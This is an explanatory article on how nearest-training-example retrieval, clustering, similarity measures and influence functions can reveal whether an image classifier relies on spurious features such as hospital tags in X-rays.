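# Using nearest training examples and clustering to check whether a classifier has learnt the right features

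## How can a classifier be right for the wrong reasons?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "arthritis" or "no arthritis" for an X-ray. Its answers can be correct for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis shortly before a hospital starts using it. The engineer doesn't know that the model bases its answers on a hospital tag visible in the X-rays.

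Some methods for catching such faults show a person the training X-rays that the model places closest to the new one, or the group of X-rays to which the new one belongs. If all of them carry the tag, a careful reader may suspect that the model relies on it. Whether that suspicion is justified depends on what it means for a model to rely on a feature, and on how models come to rely on the wrong ones.

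In the knee example, a narrowed joint is a core feature, meaning a property of the input that is relevant to the task as its designers intend it. The tag is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but is not relevant to the intended task. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature ("tag, therefore arthritis") is a shortcut. For most X-rays, the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer. They differ in a conflict case, an input whose core and spurious features point to different classes, such as a healthy knee with the tag or an arthritic knee without it. Conflict cases also occur naturally. For example, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of a large photograph collection, reports that bees on a bird feeder were classified as "hummingbird".

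### What training rewards

Nobody writes the decision rule into a modern classifier by hand. Developers collect examples with known labels and choose a loss function, which measures how far the model's output lies from the label. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the average loss over the *n* training examples small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

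Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $\ell$ the loss and $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. No term in the formula refers to bones, so parameters that detect a tag do as well as parameters that detect a narrowed joint, provided that both yield the labels. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that training will favour the spurious feature when it correlates closely with the label and is easier to learn than the core feature. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models also tend towards shortcuts when the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. A printed tag looks much the same on every X-ray, while arthritis varies in severity.

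Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer turns what it receives into a new list of numbers, which is the network's representation of the image at that layer. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used a network that reduces a hip X-ray of 299 by 299 pixels to 2,048 numbers. One can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions and find which other images lie nearby. The final layer computes the class scores from the representation it receives, so that representation must contain whatever information decides the answer, but it may also contain a good deal of other information.

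### Why held-out data can hide a shortcut

To check a classifier, developers set aside part of the data before training and measure accuracy on this held-out part. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training images, but it doesn't expose a shortcut if the held-out images contain the same spurious feature. Suppose that in both parts of the data, 95 of every 100 knees follow the pattern, with a tag on the arthritic ones and none on the healthy ones. A model that detects only the tag then scores 95%, because the conflict cases, which break the pattern and which it always gets wrong, are only 5% of the test. If the pattern has no exceptions, the model scores 100% and no test image can reveal the shortcut.

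A partial remedy is to calculate the error separately for each combination of label and spurious feature, and to report the highest error instead of the average. In the knee example, the highest error would be 100%. But this requires knowing the spurious feature in advance, a limitation that Ye and colleagues acknowledge in training methods built on the same idea. Their definition also requires a spurious feature to occur with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects this requirement because even a perfect correlation can be spurious. That seems right, since a tag that appeared on every arthritic knee and on no other would still be irrelevant to the diagnosis, and a classifier's reliance on it would be harder to detect.

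*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which helped popularise the term "shortcut", illustrates the problem with pictures of moons and stars. A classifier can sort the pictures correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position, which happened to match the type of object. A person would normally sort by shape, but a simple network trained on the pictures sorted by position. Test pictures drawn in the same way as the training pictures could not reveal which rule the network used, but pictures with systematically different sizes or positions could.

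In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a model could predict it fairly well just by recognising where an image came from. The researchers measured performance by AUC, a score that is 1 when a model ranks every sick patient above every healthy one and 0.5 when it ranks at random. The network scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. A trivial rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by institution alone scored 0.861 on the two-source test. When tested on images from a single institution, which the network could not rank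 by source, it scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

Zech and colleagues isolated the cause in a further experiment. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the two while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the Indiana scores are rough, and the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 could be partly chance. The gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is much too wide to be explained by chance. The stronger shortcut in the data had raised the held-out score without making the network any better at finding pneumonia elsewhere.

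### Clever Hans and the right features

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof, and a commission that investigated in 1904 found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse with numbers on cards. Hans got 98% of the answers right when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, he got 89% right if he could see the questioner and 6% if he could not. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then jerked their heads up a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Von Osten did not know that he was giving signals.

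Pfungst then deliberately created conflict cases. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. More than a century later, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of spurious correlations, begins with the horse.

The experiments on Hans suggest a testable definition of a classifier that "has learnt the right features". Its output should change when the core feature changes and stay the same when the spurious feature changes. Hans met neither condition, since his answers followed the number on the card only when the questioner knew it, and they changed with the questioner's posture.

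For the second condition, Adebayo and colleagues define a "spurious score". Take images that lack the tag and that the model does not assign to class *j*, the class that the tag accompanied in training. Add the tag, and count how often the answer switches to *j*:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{answer with tag} = j \;\big|\; \text{answer without tag} \neq j\big)$$

They treat a model as reliant on the tag if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its scores are below 0.1 for every signal and class they tested. A low score is evidence only about the signal tested. A model that answered "healthy" to every X-ray would score zero, and so might a model that ignored the tag and relied on the brand of scanner. The first condition therefore needs its own test, in which only the bone changes.

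It is difficult to change only one thing in an X-ray, but image generators have made it more feasible. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used one to add a single disease finding to real chest X-rays, then ran publicly available diagnostic models on the results. Adding one finding also changed the models' predictions for others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of the images edited to show fluid in the lungs, so the models may have been right to raise their predictions for an enlarged heart. That explanation is much less plausible for the change in the hernia predictions.

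### Present, used and appropriate

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the representation contains information about a feature, that the model uses this information, and that using it is appropriate to the task.

The presence of a feature in a classifier's representation is the easiest to establish. Researchers train a second, simple model, called a probe, to recover the feature from the representation. Probes often succeed. *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, cites work in which probes recovered sensitive attributes of patients. In the hip study, Badgeley and colleagues could identify the scanner model from the image with an AUC of 1.00. They also computed representations of the X-rays with a network trained on everyday pictures, and found that the scanner was the greatest source of variation among the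 X-rays. That network had not yet been trained on fractures, so the scanner was present in its representation before it could influence any diagnosis.

To test whether a classifier uses a feature, one has to break the link between that feature and the label and see how the classifier's answers change. Badgeley and colleagues did this with a fracture model that had an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary held-out images. They chose X-rays without fractures to match those with fractures. The AUC fell to 0.67 when they matched on patients' traits, such as age, sex and a recent fall, and to 0.52, which is no better than chance, when they also matched on hospital circumstances, including the scanner. The model had relied almost entirely on these variables, although the test can't show how much it relied on each. Another group's hip-fracture model still had an AUC of 0.99 after matching. Fewer variables were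 available for matching in that case, so the two results aren't fully comparable, but the second does show that the fault is avoidable.

The presence of a feature in the images doesn't show that a classifier uses it. Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to identify the hospital responded to the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right in X-rays. Their pneumonia network evidently exploited differences between hospitals, but the token was only one of many possible clues, since most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A 2024 survey by Ye and colleagues nevertheless presents pneumonia detection as a case in which networks rely on the tokens instead of on signs of disease.

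Whether a classifier should use a feature depends on the purpose of the classification, not on the network. A standard example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* is a classifier that must tell waterbirds from landbirds and relies on the background. Water in the background is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but it is the core feature if the task is to classify by habitat. A correlation can also be worth using without being causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but the moon affects both, so the relation is stable and could be useful. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that people rely on context too, and reserves the word "harmful" for a spurious feature that can by itself make the classifier predict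 a class when the object is absent.

A feature can also be the wrong one to use even if it predicts the label reliably across hospitals. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube might work in every hospital and still be of little use, because the patients who most need a diagnosis do not have a tube yet. In the hip study, a model explicitly given the patient and hospital data along with the image reached an AUC of 0.91. Using that data is fine if the aim is the best overall estimate. But if a doctor expects an independent reading of the bone and combines it with the patient's age and history, the doctor may count the same information twice. Adebayo and colleagues call a signal spurious when it predicts the label but has no meaningful connection to the process that generates the data for the task, and they hold that judging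 this ultimately takes expertise in the field.

### Explanation by example

Tests like these require someone to suspect a feature and then alter or balance it. Explanation by example requires less of the user. It doesn't change the input, and it justifies the prediction by showing other cases: "I think this is a cat because similar images were cats."

The idea is older than today's networks. In the early 1980s, Roger Schank and his students at Yale developed case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem using the solutions to similar old ones. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes the usual cycle, in which the program retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution, revises that solution where it does not fit, and retains the outcome for later problems. The retrieved case directly explains the answer because the program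 got the answer from it.

Once trained, an ordinary neural network computes its answer from its parameters, without consulting the X-rays it was trained on. To explain its answers by example, people therefore attach a separate retrieval system. Poché and colleagues call such pairs "twin systems". They discuss an early proposal by Caruana and colleagues, who compared inputs by the activity of the network's last hidden layer so that the measure of similarity would at least depend on the model.

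An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the way the model reached its output, and by its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. In the user studies cited in Poché and colleagues' survey, people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. But Poché and colleagues consider the faithfulness of similar examples as questionable as that of attribution maps, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output.

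An example can meet one standard and not the other because it displays all of its features at once. Poché and colleagues imagine two objects that are both red and round: a person may think the colour matters while the model uses the shape. The mistake would be more serious with the knee X-rays. A doctor who sees three arthritic knees beside the new one will probably look at the joints, find them narrowed in all four, and accept the diagnosis, even if the retrieval system picked those three because of their tags.

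## How are the nearest training examples found?

Whether a retrieval system returns knees with similar joints or knees with similar tags depends partly on two decisions that its builders make. They must decide at which layer of the network to compare the images, and which formula will turn two representations into a similarity score. The rest of the procedure is routine:

1. Run every training image through the trained network and record the output of the chosen layer.
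2. Do the same with the new image.
3. Score each training image by how similar its representation is to that of the new image.
4. Sort the training images by score and show the top *k*, with their labels.

In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to ResNet18, a standard image network. They had trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "automobile". For one photograph of a cat, they retrieved ten training examples, all of which showed triangular ears and most of which showed white fur around the mouth or chest.

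Dong and colleagues also took a vote among the retrieved examples, predicting the most common label. This vote is a surrogate model, meaning a simpler model that imitates another so that people can inspect it instead. At the best layers, the vote was about as accurate as the network. But two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images can still disagree on as many as 20% of them. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same answer, is a more direct measure of how well the vote imitates the network.

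### Four measures of similarity

Let $a$ be the representation of the new image and $b$ that of a training image. Three common measures are:

$$\text{Euclidean distance} = \|a-b\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

$$\text{dot product} = a\cdot b = \textstyle\sum_i a_i b_i \qquad\quad \text{cosine} = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the two points, so the nearest training example has the lowest value. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the two lists of numbers, pictured as arrows from the origin, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The dot product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both arrows.

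These measures can disagree completely. Take a new image at (1, 1) and three training images:

| Training image | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1.2, 0.9) | **0.22** | 0.990 | 2.1 |
| B (3, 3) | 2.83 | **1.000** | 6 |
| C (10, 0) | 9.06 | 0.707 | **10** |

Euclidean distance puts A first, cosine puts B first, and the dot product puts C first. Suppose the first number measures how strongly a tag shows up in a knee X-ray and the second measures how narrow the joint is, though real representations are rarely this tidy. The new X-ray has a moderate amount of both. A has nearly the same amounts, B has more of both in the same proportion, and C has a very strong tag and no narrowing. The dot product puts C first only because C's arrow is so long. If all the training arrows had the same length, the three measures would produce the same ranking.

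Gradient cosine works differently. For each example it takes the gradient of the loss, which has one number for every parameter in the network and gives the rate at which the loss on that example would rise if the parameter increased. It then computes the cosine of the two gradients:

$$g(x,y)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \qquad\quad \text{gradient cosine} = \cos\big(g(x,\hat y),\; g(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

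Two examples score highly if training on either would move the parameters in nearly the same direction. The new image $x$ has no known label, so the calculation uses $\hat y$, the class the network predicted.

Labels thus enter the score directly, whereas the other three measures compare only the images' representations. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, show what this does in a simple linear classifier, where gradient cosine splits into two factors:

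$$\cos(g,g') = \cos(r,r')\times\cos(x,x')$$

Here $r$ is the residual, the list of predicted probabilities minus the labelled answer. Suppose a classifier gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse. It predicts "cat", so the residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training cat with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has the residual (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and its cosine with the new photograph's residual is 0.98. A training dog with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has the residual (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), and the cosine is −0.84. If the inputs are brightness values, which are never negative, the second factor can't be negative, so this dog can't rank above any training cat, however much it looks like the new photograph.

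Gradients are also slow to compare, because a network can have millions of parameters. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) timed a variant of gradient cosine that uses the gradient of the class score instead of the loss. Explaining one handwritten digit took about nine minutes with a small network, and explaining one CIFAR-10 photograph with ResNet-18 took more than an hour and a half. The paper also tested compressing the gradients by random projection, which shortens long lists of numbers while roughly preserving their dot products. This cut the time per photograph to 0.016 seconds, but it took about 18 minutes of preparation and used more than five gigabytes of extra memory. Two methods that used only the last hidden layer needed about 0.003 seconds and 21 megabytes.

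### The choice of layer

The choice of layer can change the neighbours as much as the choice of formula. Dong and colleagues used different layers of ResNet18 to retrieve neighbours for a photograph of a blue car on a white background. In the earliest layers, the neighbours shared its colours and smooth texture but often not its shape. In the middle layers, the neighbours had similar bonnets, headlights and visible tyres. In the deepest layers, the neighbours tended to share the car's class, and some looked quite unlike it apart from having wheels.

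The layer also affected the accuracy of the vote far more than the number of neighbours did. For handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, the middle layers gave higher accuracy than the deepest layer. For CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues matched the network's accuracy at layers 16 and 19, but accuracy fell sharply at layer 15, where many neighbours came from other classes. Using layer 15 instead of 16 would have given users very different explanations for the same predictions.

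In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) measured fidelity as how often the label of a test image's single nearest neighbour, by cosine similarity, matched the network's prediction. They used 1,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Between the first layer and the last, the match rose from 32.8% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.2% to 99.8% on MNIST. They concluded that the last layer is the best place to look for neighbours.

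The MNIST figures also show that a high match rate can mean little. Even at the first layer, which does very little processing, the nearest neighbour's label matches the network's prediction 96% of the time, presumably because most handwritten sevens already look alike in the raw images. On the harder photographs, the nearest neighbour's label differs from the prediction in about one case in eight, even at the last layer.

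Both early and late layers have drawbacks when looking for a shortcut. At an early layer, two X-rays may be neighbours because both contain the same bright tag, even if later layers don't use it. Neighbours at the last hidden layer are close in the representation from which the network computes its answer, but they may have little in common except their class. If a network treats both a tag and a narrowed joint as signs of arthritis, an X-ray with only the tag may be next to one with only the narrowing.

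### Checking every layer

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) search for neighbours at every layer instead of choosing one. They reason that when a network misclassifies an image, some layer must have moved the image's representation away from the correct class and towards the wrong one. If the neighbours' labels conflict with the prediction, or differ between layers, the prediction may therefore be wrong.

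Their method finds 75 neighbours at each layer by cosine similarity. An early layer may produce tens of thousands of numbers per image, so comparing the new image with every training image would be slow. The method therefore uses locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar lists of numbers in the same bucket, and searches only the new image's bucket.

It then considers each possible class $j$ in turn and counts the neighbours, across all $l$ layers, that have some other label. Papernot and McDaniel call this count the nonconformity:

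$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\big|\{\,i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\,\}\big|$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. To judge whether a count is unusually high, they compute the same count for a calibration set of several hundred images that they kept out of training, using the images' correct labels. The score for class $j$ is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high:

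$$p_j(x)=\frac{\big|\{\alpha\in A : \alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}\big|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the set of calibration counts. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction, and that highest score is its credibility. A separate figure, the confidence, is 1 minus the second-highest score.

Suppose a knee classifier has four layers, which give 300 neighbours in all, 240 of them labelled "arthritis". The nonconformity is 60 for "arthritis" and 240 for "no arthritis". If 600 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of at least 60, and 15 have a nonconformity of at least 240, the scores are 0.8 and 0.02. The method predicts arthritis with a credibility of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.98. An X-ray of a hand might instead have scores of 0.03 and 0.01. The confidence would still be high, at 0.99, but the credibility of 0.03 would show that the training data support neither answer.

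Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, and its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on all three. On images that didn't belong to the task, credibility was much lower than the network's own probability for its answer. For the digit classifier, pictures of letters had an average credibility of 6% and an average probability of 33%. For the house-number classifier, photographs of animals and objects had averages of 15% and 52%. On ordinary test images, the network's probabilities followed its accuracy more closely than credibility did, although nearly all of those probabilities were above 0.8. Credibility also helped find errors in the test data, such as a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9.

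The method was easier to fool when Papernot and McDaniel altered images so that their first-layer representations resembled those of another class. This changed the prediction for 19.6% of the digits and 70.0% of the house numbers, although many of the altered images had also become ambiguous to people. A shortcut can fool the method without an attack. If nearly all the tagged knees in the training data were arthritic, a healthy knee with a tag could have arthritic neighbours at every layer, and the wrong diagnosis would look highly credible.

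Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate an error that earlier researchers had presented as evidence of bias related to skin colour. A popular image network had classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel used the last hidden layer to retrieve the ten nearest training images in the class "basketball". These images showed seven black players and three white ones, often with a ball in the air near the top of the picture. This suggested that the football might have affected the prediction, so they cropped it out, and the network then predicted "racket". The nearest training images in that class all showed white tennis players, mostly dressed in white, against a green background.

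The neighbours suggested the hypothesis, but the evidence for it came from cropping the image. Papernot and McDaniel had searched only within the predicted class, so the first set of neighbours would have been basketball pictures whatever the network had responded to. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of skin colour, and they describe their explanation as possibly complementary to the earlier one.

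### Three tests of a similarity measure

Hanawa and colleagues compared fourteen combinations of formula and layer on six datasets of images, text and tables. They proposed three tests as minimal requirements, so failing any of them would be a reason not to use a measure.

The model randomisation test comes from research on attribution maps. It ranks the training examples twice, once using the trained network and once using a network with random parameters. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure depends little on what the network learnt. The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to belong to the class that the network predicted. Otherwise, the explanation would be, for example, that an image is a cat because it resembles a dog.

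The identical subclass test is stricter. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the classes into two, so that cats and lorries, for example, might both become "class A". They trained a network on the merged labels and checked whether the top-ranked training example for a cat was another cat rather than a lorry. The test makes sense only if the network still distinguishes cats from lorries internally, even though the merged labels don't require it to. Preliminary experiments indicated that their networks did make such distinctions.

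The table gives the average success rates for some of the measures, where 1 is a perfect score. "Raw input" means comparing the inputs directly, without using the network. Influence functions estimate how much the loss on the new input would rise if a given training example were left out of training.

| Measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
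| Cosine, last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Euclidean distance, raw input | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommended gradient cosine, the only measure that did well on all three tests. They attributed the poor scores of dot products and influence functions to the problem that put image C first in the worked example. A training example with a very long arrow can score highly against almost any input, and this affects influence functions because they can also be written as a dot product. Examples with very long arrows were rare in the training data, but influence functions selected them repeatedly, whatever the class of the test image.

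Hanawa and colleagues present the randomisation test as a minimal check of faithfulness and the other two tests as checks of plausibility. They argue that plausibility matters because people who see an apparently illogical explanation may start to ignore a model even when its predictions are accurate. This supports choosing neighbours of the same class, but it has no bearing on how the network reached its answer. In the subclass test, Euclidean distance between raw inputs, which doesn't use the network, scored slightly higher than either cosine or Euclidean distance at the last hidden layer.

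The class test can lower a measure's score for returning useful information. If the nearest neighbour of an image classified as a cat is a dog, the test counts a failure, whereas Papernot and McDaniel would count the disagreement as evidence against the prediction. Gradient cosine rarely produces this warning because its formula includes the predicted label. When a network misclassifies a dog as a cat, gradient cosine compares the image with training examples as if it were a cat, and will probably return cats. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can also score highly on this test.

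Passing the randomisation test is only weak evidence that a measure is faithful. It shows that the ranking changes when the parameters do, but influence functions passed it while returning the same few examples for many different inputs. Failing the test may not be conclusive either. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports that TRAK, a method for estimating how training examples affect a model's outputs, gave informative scores even on networks with random parameters. A measure might therefore rank examples similarly on trained and untrained networks partly because both rankings contain real information about the effect of the data.

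### Later evaluations

The class and subclass tests have become standard. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) included both in *quanda*, a software toolkit for evaluating methods that relate predictions to training data, and its documentation still lists them. Bareeva and colleagues treat dependence on the model's parameters as a heuristic, or sanity check. They also warn that results from separate studies are often not comparable, because researchers implement the tests differently and make different assumptions.

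When Yolcu and colleagues repeated the class test in 2024, for example, influence functions scored 0.107 on MNIST, where guessing would score 0.1, but 0.835 on CIFAR-10. To save time, they had restricted the calculation to the network's final layer, and they suspect that the MNIST score was low because that layer had too few parameters. Hanawa and colleagues' average of 0.372 is therefore a poor guide to how influence functions will do in any particular case.

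Their variant of gradient cosine again did well, scoring 0.979 in the class test and 0.975 in the subclass test on MNIST. The compressed version scored 0.868 and 0.841 on CIFAR-10. Yolcu and colleagues also gave some training images wrong labels and measured how early those images appeared when they ranked the training set by total score over many predictions. A random ranking would score 0.5. Influence functions scored 0.991 on MNIST and 0.907 on CIFAR-10. Gradient similarity, which had been best at finding convincing examples, did worse than chance, scoring 0.030 on MNIST and, in its compressed form, 0.276 on CIFAR-10.

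*The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trade-off. In a classifier of dogs and fish, influence functions kept returning the same ambiguous training images, on which the network had a high loss. Relative influence, a variant that corrects for this, returned more varied examples. With two examples per explanation, it also raised the examples' average similarity to the input from 0.50 to 0.74.

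Nematov and colleagues then planted rules in a collection of text messages, for instance by labelling all French messages as spam, and confirmed that the model had learnt them. For messages that fell under a rule, they counted how many of the retrieved training examples also did, including those that broke it. The share was 76–82% for influence functions, depending on how many examples they retrieved, and 20–30% for relative influence. Many of the examples that would have revealed the rule had a high loss, so the correction used in relative influence, which made the explanations look more relevant, also removed much of the evidence of what the model had learnt.

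## Did the similar examples cause the prediction?

The nearest training examples are not necessarily the ones that led to a classifier's answer. A tagged knee X-ray can be very close to a new X-ray but have had almost no effect on the model, because the model would have learnt the same rule from thousands of other tagged knees, while an image that looks quite different can have had a large effect.

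*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) defines a training example's influence on a prediction as how the prediction would change if the developers had trained the model without that example. This definition doesn't involve similarity, so only experiments can show whether similar examples are also influential.

### Estimating influence without retraining

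Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that result from training on all $n$ examples, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ those that result from leaving out example $z$. The influence of $z$ on a test example is the difference in loss:

$$\text{influence of } z = L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$$

If the result is positive, the loss would be higher without $z$, so $z$ helped. To explain an answer whether or not it is correct, researchers can use the predicted class in place of the true label. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a study of text classifiers, a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score means that removal should raise it.

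Computing influence directly takes one round of training per example, so a collection of 50,000 X-rays would need 50,000 extra models. Koh and Liang instead used influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that estimates the result without retraining:

1. Give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average training loss. Removing $z$ amounts to an extra weight of $-1/n$.
2. Work out how far the best parameters shift. Before the change, the gradients of the training examples cancel out. Afterwards they must cancel again despite the extra pull from $z$, which requires a shift of about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$.
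3. Multiply this shift by the gradient of the test loss, which converts a change in the parameters into a change in that loss.
4. Set $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$:

$$\text{influence of } z \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. In directions where the loss curves sharply, shifting the parameters would quickly raise the average loss, so multiplying by $H^{-1}$ makes the estimated shift small. Gradient cosine compares the same two gradients but leaves out $H$ and the gradients' lengths.

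The Hessian $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) estimates that storing it for BERT, a language model from 2018, would take about 12 million gigabytes. Researchers therefore approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient without constructing $H$, and they often include only a few layers.

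Koh and Liang compare influence with a simple dot product of the inputs in a two-class linear model. A training example has more influence if the model still has a high loss on it, or if few other examples constrain the model in the same direction. In a model that separated handwritten 1s from 7s, some training 7s made the model less sure that a test 7 was a 7. A dot product of the raw images can't identify these harmful examples because it is never negative.

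### A case small enough to solve exactly

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, analyse a model simple enough to work out exactly. It predicts a number from two features with the formula $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. They fit it by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The true rule is $y=x_1+x_2$, but $x_2$ is zero at every training point except $(0,c)$, so only that point carries information about the second feature.

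Let $c$ be 10 and the penalty 1. The fitted weight on the second feature is

$$w_2=\frac{c^2}{c^2+\lambda}=\frac{100}{101}$$

so the model predicts 100/101, or about 0.990, for a test point at (0, 1), where the true value is 1. In ridge regression this prediction splits exactly into one contribution per training point. For a test point on the second axis, a training point's contribution is proportional to its own second coordinate. Every point on the first axis therefore contributes zero, and the whole 100/101 comes from (0, 10).

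Suppose one of the points on the first axis is (0.1, 0). Its distance from the test point is about 1.005, while (0, 10) is 9 away. A search by Euclidean distance would therefore present (0.1, 0) as the better explanation, although removing it would not change the prediction. This comparison of distances is not part of Bacha and George's original example. Cosine similarity and the dot product would both rank (0, 10) first, so the comparison counts against Euclidean distance but not against every measure of similarity.

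The same example also shows that influence functions can greatly underestimate the effect of removing a training point. Removing (0, 10) and refitting the model lowers the prediction from 0.990 to 0, but the influence formula predicts a fall of only 0.0098, which is 101 times too small. The formula assumes that $H$ stays the same when the point is removed. In fact, the curvature along the second feature drops from 101 to 1, because (0, 10) contributes 100 units and the penalty contributes only one.

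With a second copy of (0, 10), the prediction would be 200/201, or 0.995. Removing one copy would lower it to 0.990, and removing both would lower it to 0. Each copy therefore looks almost irrelevant when removed alone, even though the two together account for the entire prediction.

A shortcut in a large dataset works much the same way. If 5,000 arthritic knees carry the tag, deleting any one of them will barely affect the model, and a list of the most influential single examples may not include them. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of larger changes, such as removing all the patients from one hospital. Nine years later, *Under the Influence* (2026) still lists the failure to capture group effects as a known limitation of influence functions.

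Influence is much easier to interpret when few examples are responsible. Koh and Liang used the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to train a model to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of them had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who hadn't returned, so that three of the remaining four had. A model trained on the remaining records misclassified many children in the test data. Its weights didn't make the cause obvious, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But for a misclassified child, the four children left in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

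### Do the estimates match retraining?

For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched what happened when they removed examples and retrained. They also tested a small neural network with 2,616 parameters. Among its 100 most influential training images, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.86. But in that test they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting from scratch.

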